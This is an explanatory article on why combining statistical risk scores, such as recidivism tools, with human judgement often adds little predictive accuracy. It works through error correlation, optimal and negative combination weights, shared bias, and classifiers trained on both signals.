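# Why combining a risk score with human judgement often fails to improve prediction

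## Risk scores, human judgements and what counts as an improvement

A risk score is a number from a statistical tool that expresses how likely an outcome is in a given case. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and doctors and child welfare agencies use similar tools for their own predictions. In most of these settings, a person also judges the case and usually makes the decision. Researchers who have combined the score with human judgement have often found that prediction improves only slightly or not at all, even though many people expect the two together to predict better than either alone because a tool and a person work differently and should make different mistakes.

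Much of the reason that combining a risk score with human judgement adds little is that the two often make mistakes on the same cases, so neither has much chance to correct the other. This overlap usually makes the gain small, which is easily confused with the stronger claim that it makes the gain exactly zero. The stronger claim holds only under rather special conditions.

### One defendant, two predictions

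Suppose police have charged Daniel with burglary. He is 23, with three prior convictions and a juvenile record. A hypothetical tool gives two points for being under 25, one point for each prior conviction up to five, and one for a juvenile record, so Daniel has six points out of eight. Of 200 earlier defendants with six points, police arrested 120 again within two years. The tool therefore gives Daniel a risk score of 0.60, and it gives the same score to anyone else with six points, however much they differ from him in other ways.

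Real tools use longer lists, which include fixed facts, such as criminal history, and items that can change, such as employment or drug use. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues describe the use of these tools at every stage of the American court and correctional system, from pretrial release to prison housing and probation. They also note that hardly anyone recommends following a score blindly.

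A human judgement is a person's own prediction for the same case, given as a yes or no, a rating or a probability. Suppose a probation officer reads Daniel's file, interviews him and puts the probability at 0.40, because he started a job last month and has moved in with his sister. Those two facts are private information, which the officer can use but the tool never receives. Private information is the main reason to expect a person to add anything, but it does not guarantee better prediction. Holsinger and colleagues point out that a decision-maker in a real case has to deal with a lot of material, much of it irrelevant to risk and some of it biasing.

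### Measuring a mistake

The outcome is 1 if Daniel has a new arrest within two years and 0 if he does not. The error of a prediction is the prediction minus the outcome. If there is a new arrest, the tool's error is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 and the officer's is −0.60. If there is none, the errors are +0.60 and +0.40. Squared error is the error multiplied by itself, which gives large misses more weight. If there is a new arrest, it is 0.16 for the tool and 0.36 for the officer. The usual summary is the average squared error over many cases.

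Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, any two probability estimates strictly between 0 and 1 err in the same direction on a given case. Their errors therefore overlap somewhat even when neither estimate reflects a mistake. Part of this overlap comes from irreducible uncertainty, the part of the outcome that no predictor could foresee from the available information.

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 60 of every 100 defendants with a score of 0.60 should have a new arrest. If only 40 do, the tool overstates the risk of that group. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If half of all defendants have a new arrest, a tool that gives every defendant 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

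The AUC (area under the curve) measures this ability to tell cases apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defendants who had a new arrest scored 0.8 and 0.5, and three defendants without one scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a defendant who had a new arrest with one who did not. The defendant with the new arrest has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would leave the AUC unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

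### Seven right out of ten

Courts often need a yes-or-no answer, and a cut-off turns a probability into one. With a cut-off at 0.5, the tool predicts a new arrest for Daniel and the officer does not. The table below compares a tool's yes-or-no predictions for ten invented defendants with those of two officers.

| Case | New arrest? | Tool | Officer A (separate mistakes) | Officer B (shared mistakes) |
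|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |
| 6 | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 7 | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 8 | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| 9 | No | No | No | No |
| 10 | No | No | No | No |
| Right | | 7 | 7 | 7 |

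Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, which is 70% for all three. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest for whom the prediction was yes. For the tool, it is two out of five, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest for whom the prediction was no. For the tool, it is one out of five, or 20%. Officer A has the same accuracy, but a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%.

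Error correlation measures how much two predictors err on the same cases and in the same direction. If each wrong yes counts as +1, each wrong no as −1 and each right answer as 0, the tool's errors have a correlation of 0.03 with Officer A's, which is close to unrelated, and 1 with Officer B's.

Someone who always knew which predictor to believe would get all ten cases right with the tool and Officer A, but only seven with the tool and Officer B. In practice nobody knows this, and the yes-or-no answers aren't enough to work it out. The tool and Officer A agree on four cases and are right each time. In four of the six disagreements, the tool's answer is yes and the officer's is no, and two of those four defendants had a new arrest. In the other two, the answers are reversed, and one of the two defendants had a new arrest. Any rule based only on these answers therefore gets three of the six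 disagreements right (on average, if it tosses a coin), which brings the total to seven out of ten, the same as each predictor alone.

This changes if the predictors express degrees of confidence. Suppose that each gives a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 when right and 0.6 or 0.4 when wrong. In case 3 the tool's 0.8 and Officer A's 0.4 average to 0.6, which is a correct yes. The same happens in every other disagreement, so the average gets all ten cases right, and the mean squared error falls from 0.136 to 0.112. Averaging the tool with Officer B changes nothing, because the two give the same number every time. Combining predictors that make different mistakes can therefore improve accuracy, but only if there is some sign of which one is likely to be wrong.

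### The older debate: clinical and statistical prediction

People were comparing formulas with experts long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

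Psychologists came to call the expert's method clinical prediction and the formula's method statistical, or mechanical, prediction. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two. After a later correction to one study, the formula had done at least as well as the expert in every comparison. Extra information did not give the experts an advantage. In a 1943 study, college counsellors used an interview, an eight-page personal record and test results to predict students' grades. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for female students and more accurate for male students.

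In the largest tally, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, clinicians were about as accurate as the formula, even though in a majority of the studies they had all the information that went into it and more.

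This record gave people reason to hope that a combination would work, even though it looks discouraging for human judgement. In many studies the two methods were about equally accurate, and Grove and Meehl observe that in most settings they give different predictions in a sizable percentage of cases. In this respect they look much like the tool and Officer A. Reviewers also concluded that people are good at gathering information and poor at weighing it, which suggests a division of labour.

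Some clinicians saw no need to choose between statistical and clinical prediction, since in practice they used both. Grove and Meehl objected that the two can conflict. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do poorly, the dean cannot both admit and reject him. Their objection holds when someone must choose between two predictions, but a formula can also take the expert's opinion as an input. Grove and Meehl themselves say that a skilled clinician's rating may go into an equation like any other fact. The expert can instead be given the formula's prediction, but an early review, by Sawyer in 1966, found that statistical prediction was still more accurate than the predictions of experts who had the statistical result.

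### Three ways of combining

The simplest way to combine the two predictions is to average them with equal weights. If the tool gives Daniel 0.60 and the officer gives him 0.40, the average is 0.50. This requires no past data, but the weights stay equal even if one predictor is much better than the other.

A classifier trained on both signals replaces the equal weights with a rule learned from past cases in which the score, the judgement and the outcome were all recorded. The rule may simply be a weighted average. With weights of 0.7 on the tool and 0.3 on the officer, Daniel gets 0.54. A more flexible classifier can vary the weights from case to case, for instance by relying more on the officer when a defendant is older. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used plain averages, learned averages and more flexible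 models to combine lay people's predictions with COMPAS, a commercial recidivism tool. Both fixed and learned rules of this kind are hybrid models.

Courts usually show the score to a person instead, who then decides. An officer whose own estimate is 0.40 and who sees a score of 0.60 may move to 0.50, keep her estimate, or adopt the tool's. She may treat two similar defendants differently, depending on how busy she is that day and how much she trusts the tool.

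Averages and classifiers are calculations that give the same output for the same inputs, so anyone who has the records can work out how well the rule would have done. The officer's use of a score is behaviour, which researchers have to observe. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) makes much the same distinction between an algorithm that merges predictions, which designers control, and a human decision-maker, whom they do not.

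A hybrid model can combine a risk score with a judgement that an officer recorded before she saw the score. Once she has seen it, her judgement partly reflects the score, and the record no longer shows what she would have predicted alone. A good result for the hybrid model is therefore weak evidence about how well an officer predicts when she can see the score. Even if she predicts poorly in that setting, combining the score with her independent judgement might still improve prediction.

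### Better than the person, the tool, or both

A combined prediction can be better than the person, the tool, or both, and complementarity means it is better than both. Donahue and colleagues, following earlier work by Bansal and others, define this as the combined system having strictly lower expected loss than the better of the two alone. Loss is any measure of error that one wants to keep low.

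Their invented medical example shows how far apart these benchmarks can lie. A doctor working alone has an average loss of 0.75 and an algorithm has 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and a doctor who uses the algorithm might end up at any of three levels:

- At 0.79 the combination is worse than either alone. The doctor keeps to her own opinion on the patients she judges badly and defers to the algorithm on those she judges better than it does.
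- At 0.53 it beats the doctor and loses to the algorithm. She now gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever of the two is stronger on each kind of patient, but their strengths are not different enough for this to pay.
- At 0.45 it beats both. The weights are the same as at 0.53, and the strengths differ more: the doctor's loss is 1.15 on one kind of patient and 0.35 on the other, against 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm.

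Donahue and colleagues count a combination of person and tool that beats the person as an improvement on a status quo in which the person works alone. That is a fair standard where the law or good sense requires a human decision, but it is much too easy as a test of whether combining helps. When the tool is the stronger predictor, a combination can beat the person just by retaining some of the tool's accuracy, and the hospital with a loss of 0.53 would predict better without the doctor's opinion. Beating the tool is just as easy when the person is the stronger predictor.

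To predict more accurately than both the risk score and the human judgement, a combination must use incremental information, which is the information one adds about the outcome once the other is known. Suppose an officer is right in 60% of cases, a tool in 70%, and the two together in 68%. The combination is eight percentage points more accurate than the officer, but the court would have predicted more accurately with the tool alone.

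## How averaging cancels error, and how correlation limits it

Averaging improves prediction when errors cancel. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. Guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. If nearly everyone had guessed too high, the average would have been too high as well.

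### The error of a plain average

Suppose a tool and an officer are both unbiased, which means that each one's errors average zero over many cases. The standard deviation of each one's errors is then the square root of the mean squared error, and it measures the typical size of an error. Call the smaller standard deviation s1, the larger s2, and the correlation between their errors r.

If the errors on one case are e1 and e2, the average of the two predictions has an error of (e1 + e2)/2. Its square is (e1² + e2² + 2·e1·e2)/4. Over many cases, e1² averages s1², e2² averages s2², and the product e1·e2 averages r·s1·s2. The mean squared error of the average is therefore:

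(s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2)/4

If the two predictors are equally accurate, with errors that each have standard deviation s, this simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2. The table shows the error of the average relative to the error of either predictor alone, which is set to 1.

| Error correlation r | Mean squared error of the average | Typical size of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
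| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging two equally accurate predictors halves the mean squared error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5%, which is easy to miss in a small study. The gain disappears only when the correlation is 1.

The value of r depends on what counts as an error. For the tool and Officer A, the yes-or-no mistakes on the ten invented defendants had a correlation of only 0.03. The errors in their probabilities have a correlation of roughly two-thirds, because for each defendant both probabilities miss in the same direction. With that value, the formula gives the mean squared error of about 0.11 found earlier for their average. Using 0.03 instead would give about 0.07, which is too low.

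For a single case, the squared error of the average prediction equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions. If Daniel has a new arrest, the squared errors are 0.16 for the tool and 0.36 for the officer, with a mean of 0.26. Their predictions differ by 0.20, and a quarter of the square of that is 0.01, so the average prediction of 0.50 has a squared error of 0.25. The average's squared error can therefore never exceed the mean of the two squared errors, but it can easily exceed the better predictor's, which is the relevant comparison for complementarity. Even with uncorrelated errors, a plain average beats the better predictor only if the other's typical miss is less than about 1.73 times as large.

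### Giving the better predictor more weight

One remedy is to give the better predictor more weight. Bates and Granger (1969) did this with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose its weight. They found that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and Reid, who published at about the same time, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

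Give the better predictor a weight of w and the other a weight of 1 − w. The mean squared error of the combination is then:

w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point, where the slope is zero, gives the best weights:

- Better predictor: (s2² − r·s1·s2)/(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)
- Worse predictor: (s1² − r·s1·s2)/(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

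Putting these weights back into the expression gives the smallest mean squared error that a weighted average can reach:

s1²·s2²·(1 − r²)/(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

Suppose the officer's typical error is 1.5 times the tool's, so s2 = 1.5·s1. The next table shows mean squared error as a multiple of the tool's, so any figure above 1 means the court would do better with the tool alone.

| Error correlation r | Plain average | Best weights | Best weight on the officer |
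|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 0.78 | −0.64 |

The plain average stops helping when the correlation reaches only 0.25. With the best weights, the combination keeps a small advantage until the correlation reaches 0.67. Above 0.67, combining helps again, but only by giving the officer's judgement a negative weight.

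### Where the gain is exactly zero

Subtracting the smallest reachable error from s1², the error of the better predictor, gives the gain from combining:

s1²·(s1 − r·s2)²/(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

The top line contains a square, so the gain cannot be negative, and it is zero only when r = s1/s2. In the example, that is 1/1.5, or 0.67. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues prove that combining any number of unbiased forecasts with the best fixed weights gives a smaller error than the best single forecast, except under one exact condition. For two forecasts, that condition is r = s1/s2.

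An officer who copies the tool's score and then moves it up or down at random would meet this condition. Her errors are the tool's errors plus unrelated noise, so their correlation with the tool's errors is exactly s1/s2. Her opinion adds no information to the score, so the best weight for it is zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) mention the same case in *Too similar to combine*.

Real officers do not behave like this, and a correlation will almost never equal s1/s2 exactly. But the gain depends on the square of the distance from that point, so it is also tiny at nearby correlations. In the example, it stays below 5% at every correlation between about 0.5 and 0.8. A study of a few hundred cases could easily find no improvement in that range even though the true gain is not zero.

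It is less intuitive that the gain returns at high correlations. Suppose the officer's errors are always exactly one and a half times the tool's. If the true value is 1 and the tool predicts 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, the officer is 0.3 too low and predicts 0.7. Three times the tool's prediction minus twice the officer's gives the true value, since 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 1, and the same formula is right in every other case. The officer's prediction helps because the gap between it and the tool's shows how far off the tool is, and in which direction.

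A weaker version of this happens whenever the correlation is above s1/s2. With r = 0.9, the best weights turn Daniel's 0.60 from the tool and 0.40 from the officer into 0.73, which is higher than either. The officer tends to miss in the same direction as the tool but by more, so when her figure is lower, both are probably too low. Physicists use the same formula to combine measurements from different experiments. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, warns that assuming a correlation of 1 is not always cautious, because the combined estimate's error peaks at r = s1/s2 and falls as r rises further.

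### Why negative weights are rarely usable

The calculations above assume that s1, s2 and r are known. In practice people estimate them from past cases, and negative weights can greatly increase the error if the estimates are wrong. Suppose a court believes that r is 0.9 and gives the officer a weight of −0.64, expecting to cut the mean squared error by 22%. If r is really 0.67, the mean squared error rises by 51% instead.

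The weights are most sensitive to such mistakes when two predictors are nearly equally accurate and highly correlated. If the officer's typical error is only 10% larger than the tool's, and the true correlation between their errors is 0.90, the best weight on her opinion is 0.04. In a sample of 30 cases, the estimated correlation will usually fall between about 0.80 and 0.95. At 0.80 the formula gives her a weight of 0.27, and at 0.95 it gives her −0.38, even if the two standard deviations are known exactly. Radchenko and colleagues find more generally that negative weights are best in theory precisely where small errors in the inputs cause large changes in the weights.

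A negative weight causes two further problems for risk scores in particular. It can produce an impossible probability. With the weights for r = 0.9, for example, a tool's 0.90 and an officer's 0.50 combine to 1.15. It also makes the combined risk fall as the officer's estimate rises, which would be very hard to defend in front of a judge.

Positive weights are uncertain too. Claeskens and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, this uncertainty adds error equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two predictions. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate and have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are one half each, and a plain average uses them without needing any data. A weight estimated by regression from 20 past cases will typically miss one half by about 0.5, so it may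 well be near 0 or 1. Because the two predictions are so similar, this adds only about 5% to the mean squared error, but averaging reduces the error by only about 5% at that correlation.

Simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly done better than combinations whose weights should be optimal, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast Combinations*, a 2006 review by Timmermann, reports that simple combinations that ignore the correlation between errors often beat more refined ones. Bates and Granger had themselves suggested ignoring it. According to Wang and colleagues, Newbold and Granger in 1974 and Winkler and Makridakis in 1983 tested many more series and found that combinations ignoring correlations did better than those that tried to allow for them. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple equal-weight combination came third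 for yearly series.

A common compromise is to weight each predictor by the inverse of its mean squared error and ignore the correlation. In the example with s2 = 1.5·s1, the tool gets a weight of 0.69 and the officer 0.31. This combination beats the tool alone if the correlation is below 0.48. The limit is 0.25 for a plain average and 0.67 for the best weights.

Estimation error may not explain the whole puzzle. This standard explanation works best when the ideal weights are close to equal, so that a plain average loses very little accuracy. But *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that simple fixed weights are hard to beat even when they are far from ideal. Averages also don't always win. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-examination of an earlier forecasting competition, in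 which the one combination tested beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this can help because forbidding negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and correlations that produced them. Radchenko and colleagues agree that it usually makes the weights more stable, but they argue that zero is an arbitrary limit. They let the data choose how negative the weights could be for forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, and cut errors by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment compared with equal weights. Negative weights can therefore be useful if they are limited carefully.

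Most of this evidence comes from economic series, which may have only a few dozen past observations. An agency with thousands of recorded cases can estimate a single weight precisely enough that the estimation error is negligible. It still has to assume that the people, the tool and the defendants will keep behaving as they did in the records.

### A bias that both predictors share

The formulas so far assume that neither predictor is biased. Suppose instead that the tool and the officer both overstate every defendant's risk by 0.10, on top of their other errors. If the tool has a weight of 0.7 and the officer 0.3, the combination overstates the risk by 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10, which is 0.10. Any weights that add to one, including negative ones, give the same result. The bias adds 0.01 to the mean squared error of the tool, the officer and every weighted average of the two.

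The error correlation does not reveal a shared bias, because it measures how errors vary around their own average. Both predictors can be much too high even when r is zero. Biases in opposite directions at least partly cancel. If the tool overstated risk by 0.10 and the officer understated it by 0.06, their plain average would be only 0.02 too high.

Kim and colleagues found a shared bias in forecasts of electricity demand. European grid operators publish a forecast for the following day, then a provisional figure for actual demand, and a settled figure up to three months later. Kim and colleagues combined the operators' forecasts with corrected versions, using the provisional figures to train the corrections and set the weights. In Italy, the combination's mean squared error was 10.1% lower than the operator's when measured against the provisional figures, but 6.2% higher when the same predictions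 were measured against the settled figures. The two sets of figures for Italy differ by 9.4% on average, and every forecast in the combination was off in the same direction.

Changing the weights could not have fixed this, as long as they added up to one. The direct remedy for a constant bias is to subtract it, but estimating its size requires data on outcomes. The correction can also go out of date. Kim and colleagues rescaled the operators' forecasts by the past ratio between settled and provisional demand. In Italy, where the ratio was stable, this cut the mean squared error by 82%. In Denmark, where the ratio had shifted by three percentage points, it raised the error by 66%.

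### Adding more people of the same kind

Galton's crowd had 787 members, so it is natural to ask whether a larger group would solve the problem. Suppose n people judge each case, all equally accurate, with the same error correlation r between every pair. Squaring the sum of their errors gives n squared terms, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) products, each averaging r·s². Dividing by n² gives the mean squared error of the group's average:

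s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)/n

If m people had completely unrelated errors, their average would have a mean squared error of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)·r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| People in the group | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
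| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred estimates is only slightly more accurate than the average of three independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, Galton's 787 guesses would be equivalent to about ten independent guesses. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly when sources are dependent.

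Each person's error has a part that everyone in the group shares and an individual part. With r = 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the mean squared error. Averaging over ten people reduces the individual part of the mean squared error to a tenth of its size, and averaging over a thousand reduces it to almost nothing. The shared part stays the same however many people are included. Subtracting a fixed amount does not remove it either, because the shared error can be too high for one defendant and too low for the next.

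Adding one predictor of a different kind can reduce error more than adding many similar ones. If twenty equally accurate people make errors that have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, their average has 0.62 times the mean squared error of one person, and adding more people could not bring it below 0.60. Adding a single tool that is only as accurate as one person, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each person's, lowers it to 0.52 if the tool gets a weight of about 0.31 and the people's average gets the rest.

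There is some evidence that people and machines can differ in this way. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked people and image-recognition programs to label 4,800 photographs, many of them obscured by added noise. They then estimated the correlation between two labellers' underlying confidence, after accounting for the correct label. It was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs, but only about 0.4 for a person and a program. They also found a threshold much like s1/s2. A higher correlation between person and program lowers the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker one's performance to the stronger one's. However, recognising an obscured photograph is very different from predicting an arrest, and the judgements of a person and a risk tool that both rely mainly on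 a defendant's age and record may be much more correlated.

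## What a classifier trained on both signals can gain

A classifier trained on past cases can learn how often the outcome followed each combination of risk score and human judgement, whereas a weighted average uses the same weights in every case.

### What the classifier learns

Let Y be the outcome (a new arrest), S the risk score and H the human judgement. P(Y|S) is the probability of a new arrest among defendants with a given score. A classifier trained on both signals estimates P(Y|S,H), the probability among defendants with a given score and a given judgement.

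Police rearrested 120 of the 200 earlier defendants with Daniel's score, so P(Y|S) is 0.60. Suppose an officer had rated 100 of them as lower risk and 100 as higher risk, and police rearrested 55 of the lower-risk group and 65 of the higher-risk group. The classifier can then replace 0.60 with 0.55 or 0.65, depending on her rating.

The best way to rank defendants using both signals is by P(Y|S,H), the probability of the outcome given the tool's score and the officer's judgement. *Combining several screening tests* proves this for medical screening by showing that, at any given false positive rate, ranking people by this probability detects at least as many true cases as any other rule based on the same tests. Those other rules include using only the tool's score or only the officer's judgement, so with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible classifier trained on both cannot do worse than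 the better of the two.

### The gain in squared error

The size of the improvement has a simple form. For any defendant, the error of a prediction based on the score alone splits into two parts:

P(Y|S) − Y = [P(Y|S) − P(Y|S,H)] + [P(Y|S,H) − Y]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Among defendants with the same score and the same judgement, the first bracket is a fixed number and the second averages zero, so the product averages zero too. The mean squared error therefore falls by the average of:

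(P(Y|S,H) − P(Y|S))²

Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) derive the same expression for medical risk models in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*. In the example, the officer's rating moves each prediction by 0.05, so the mean squared error falls by 0.05², or 0.0025, from 0.24 to 0.2375. Because the formula squares the shift in probability, a small shift produces a very small gain.

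The baseline for a classifier trained on both signals has to be a classifier trained on the score alone. If a tool gave 0.60 to a group in which police rearrested only 40%, either classifier would learn to correct the error, so the improvement would not be due to the officer's judgement.

With few past cases, adding an informative judgement can make predictions worse. A classifier without the officer's rating estimates one rate for defendants with Daniel's score, but adding her rating means estimating two, each from half as many cases. With 20 past cases in each half, the additional estimation error is about 0.006, more than twice the gain of 0.0025. The classifier needs roughly 95 past cases with this score before the officer's rating helps on average. A simpler model that assumes her rating has a similar effect at every score can work with fewer cases, but its predictions will be worse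 if the assumption is wrong.

### Incremental information and correlated errors

The gain in squared error is zero only if P(Y|S,H) equals P(Y|S) in practically every case. The officer's judgement then adds no incremental information, meaning that among defendants with the same score, it is unrelated to what happens next.

The condition is easy to confuse with correlated errors, but a low error correlation does not prove that a judgement adds anything. Suppose the officer writes 0.55 for her lower-risk group and 0.65 for her higher-risk group. Within these 200 cases, the correlation between her errors and the tool's is 0.995, because both predictions are close to 0.60. A colleague who writes 0.9 or 0.1 at random has a lower error correlation with the tool, about 0.77, because the random choices add further errors. Yet the first officer's ratings improve on the tool, while the colleague's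 are worthless.

Accuracy is an equally poor guide to whether an expert can add to an algorithm's prediction. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two facts. An algorithm uses one of them precisely but has no data on the other. An expert sees both but only notes whether each is high or low, with some random error. The algorithm can be much more accurate than this expert, even though her prediction reflects a fact that no algorithm trained on the available data could use. Another expert might react only to the fact the algorithm already has, and so add nothing. Comparing each expert's accuracy with the algorithm's would not show which expert adds information.

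Alur and colleagues report a real example from a hospital emergency department. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding contained information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

Whether a judgement adds information also depends on what it is added to. The hypothetical tool that scored Daniel stops counting prior convictions at five. An officer who notices that a defendant has twelve may add information to the score without having any private information, because the tool had the full count and discarded part of it. A better tool could recover that fact from the file, but not what the officer learned in an interview. Alur and colleagues allow for testing a judgement against either a particular algorithm's prediction or all the data that an algorithm could have used.

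### Why accuracy can stay the same

The officer's rating lowered the squared error in the example but didn't change any yes-or-no predictions. With a cut-off at 0.5, the tool predicts a new arrest for all 200 defendants and is right about 120 of them. The classifier's estimates of 0.55 and 0.65 are both above the cut-off, so it makes the same 200 predictions and its accuracy is also 60%.

Now suppose the officer separates the defendants more sharply, so that police arrest 45 of the 100 defendants in her lower-risk group and 75 of the 100 in her higher-risk group. The classifier now predicts no new arrest for the lower-risk group and a new arrest for the higher-risk group. It is right about 55 defendants in the first group and 75 in the second, which raises accuracy to 65%. Additional information improves accuracy only if it moves some cases across the cut-off, and the gain from each of those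 cases is small if its new probability is close to 0.5.

The cut-off also determines which information affects the decision. If a court acted only on probabilities above 0.60, the weaker rating would change what happens to half of these defendants. Accuracy would not reflect this because it weights both kinds of mistake equally.

By contrast, Pepe and colleagues prove that the AUC of P(Y|S,H) equals the AUC of P(Y|S) only when H carries no incremental information. In the example with rates of 0.55 and 0.65, the tool cannot rank the 200 defendants, so its AUC within the group is 0.5, and the officer's rating raises it to 0.55. However, the theorem concerns the true probabilities, and a study has only estimates. In Pepe and colleagues' simulations, the usual tests for a change in AUC should have given a false positive 5% of the time when the new predictor was worthless, but did so less than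 0.5% of the time, even with 100 people who had the outcome and 900 who did not. Tests this conservative also miss real improvements, so a statistically insignificant change in AUC is weak evidence that a judgement adds nothing.

### Two yes-or-no answers

Combining two yes-or-no signals may not improve accuracy at all. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants are arrested again and 500 are not. The tool and the officer are each right about 70% of the defendants in each group, and they agree with each other equally often in both groups.

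If the tool and the officer agree, a classifier should follow them. If the tool predicts a new arrest and the officer does not, the tool is right when there is a new arrest and the officer is right when there is none. Equal accuracy and equal overlap make these two cases equally common, so the probability of a new arrest is exactly 0.5. The same is true when the predictions are reversed. The classifier therefore can do no better than chance when the two disagree, as was the case with the tool and Officer A.

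| Correlation of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Best rule gets right | Oracle gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 490 | 90 | 420 | 700 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 595 | 195 | 210 | 700 | 805 |
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

The best rule gets 700 cases right at every correlation, even under complete independence. Less overlap means fewer cases in which both are wrong but also fewer in which both are right, and the two effects cancel.

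The last column shows the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary chooser who always picks the right signal if there is one. Because an oracle fails only when both signals are wrong, its accuracy is much higher when their mistakes are less correlated. No real rule can match it, because always picking the right signal in a disagreement would require knowing the outcome. An oracle choosing between two independent coin tosses would be right 75% of the time, and one choosing between someone who always answers yes and someone who always answers no would always be right. High oracle accuracy therefore shows only that the signals often disagree, not that anyone could exploit the disagreements.

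In this example, the officer's answer adds information to the tool's. If the two signals are independent, the probability of a new arrest is 0.84 when both are yes, compared with 0.70 when the tool's is yes and the officer's is unknown. The mean squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.18 and the AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but accuracy does not improve.

If the officer is less accurate than the tool but otherwise symmetric, the best rule is to follow the tool whenever the two disagree. If the tool is 70% accurate and the officer 60%, the combination is 70% accurate, however strongly the two are correlated.

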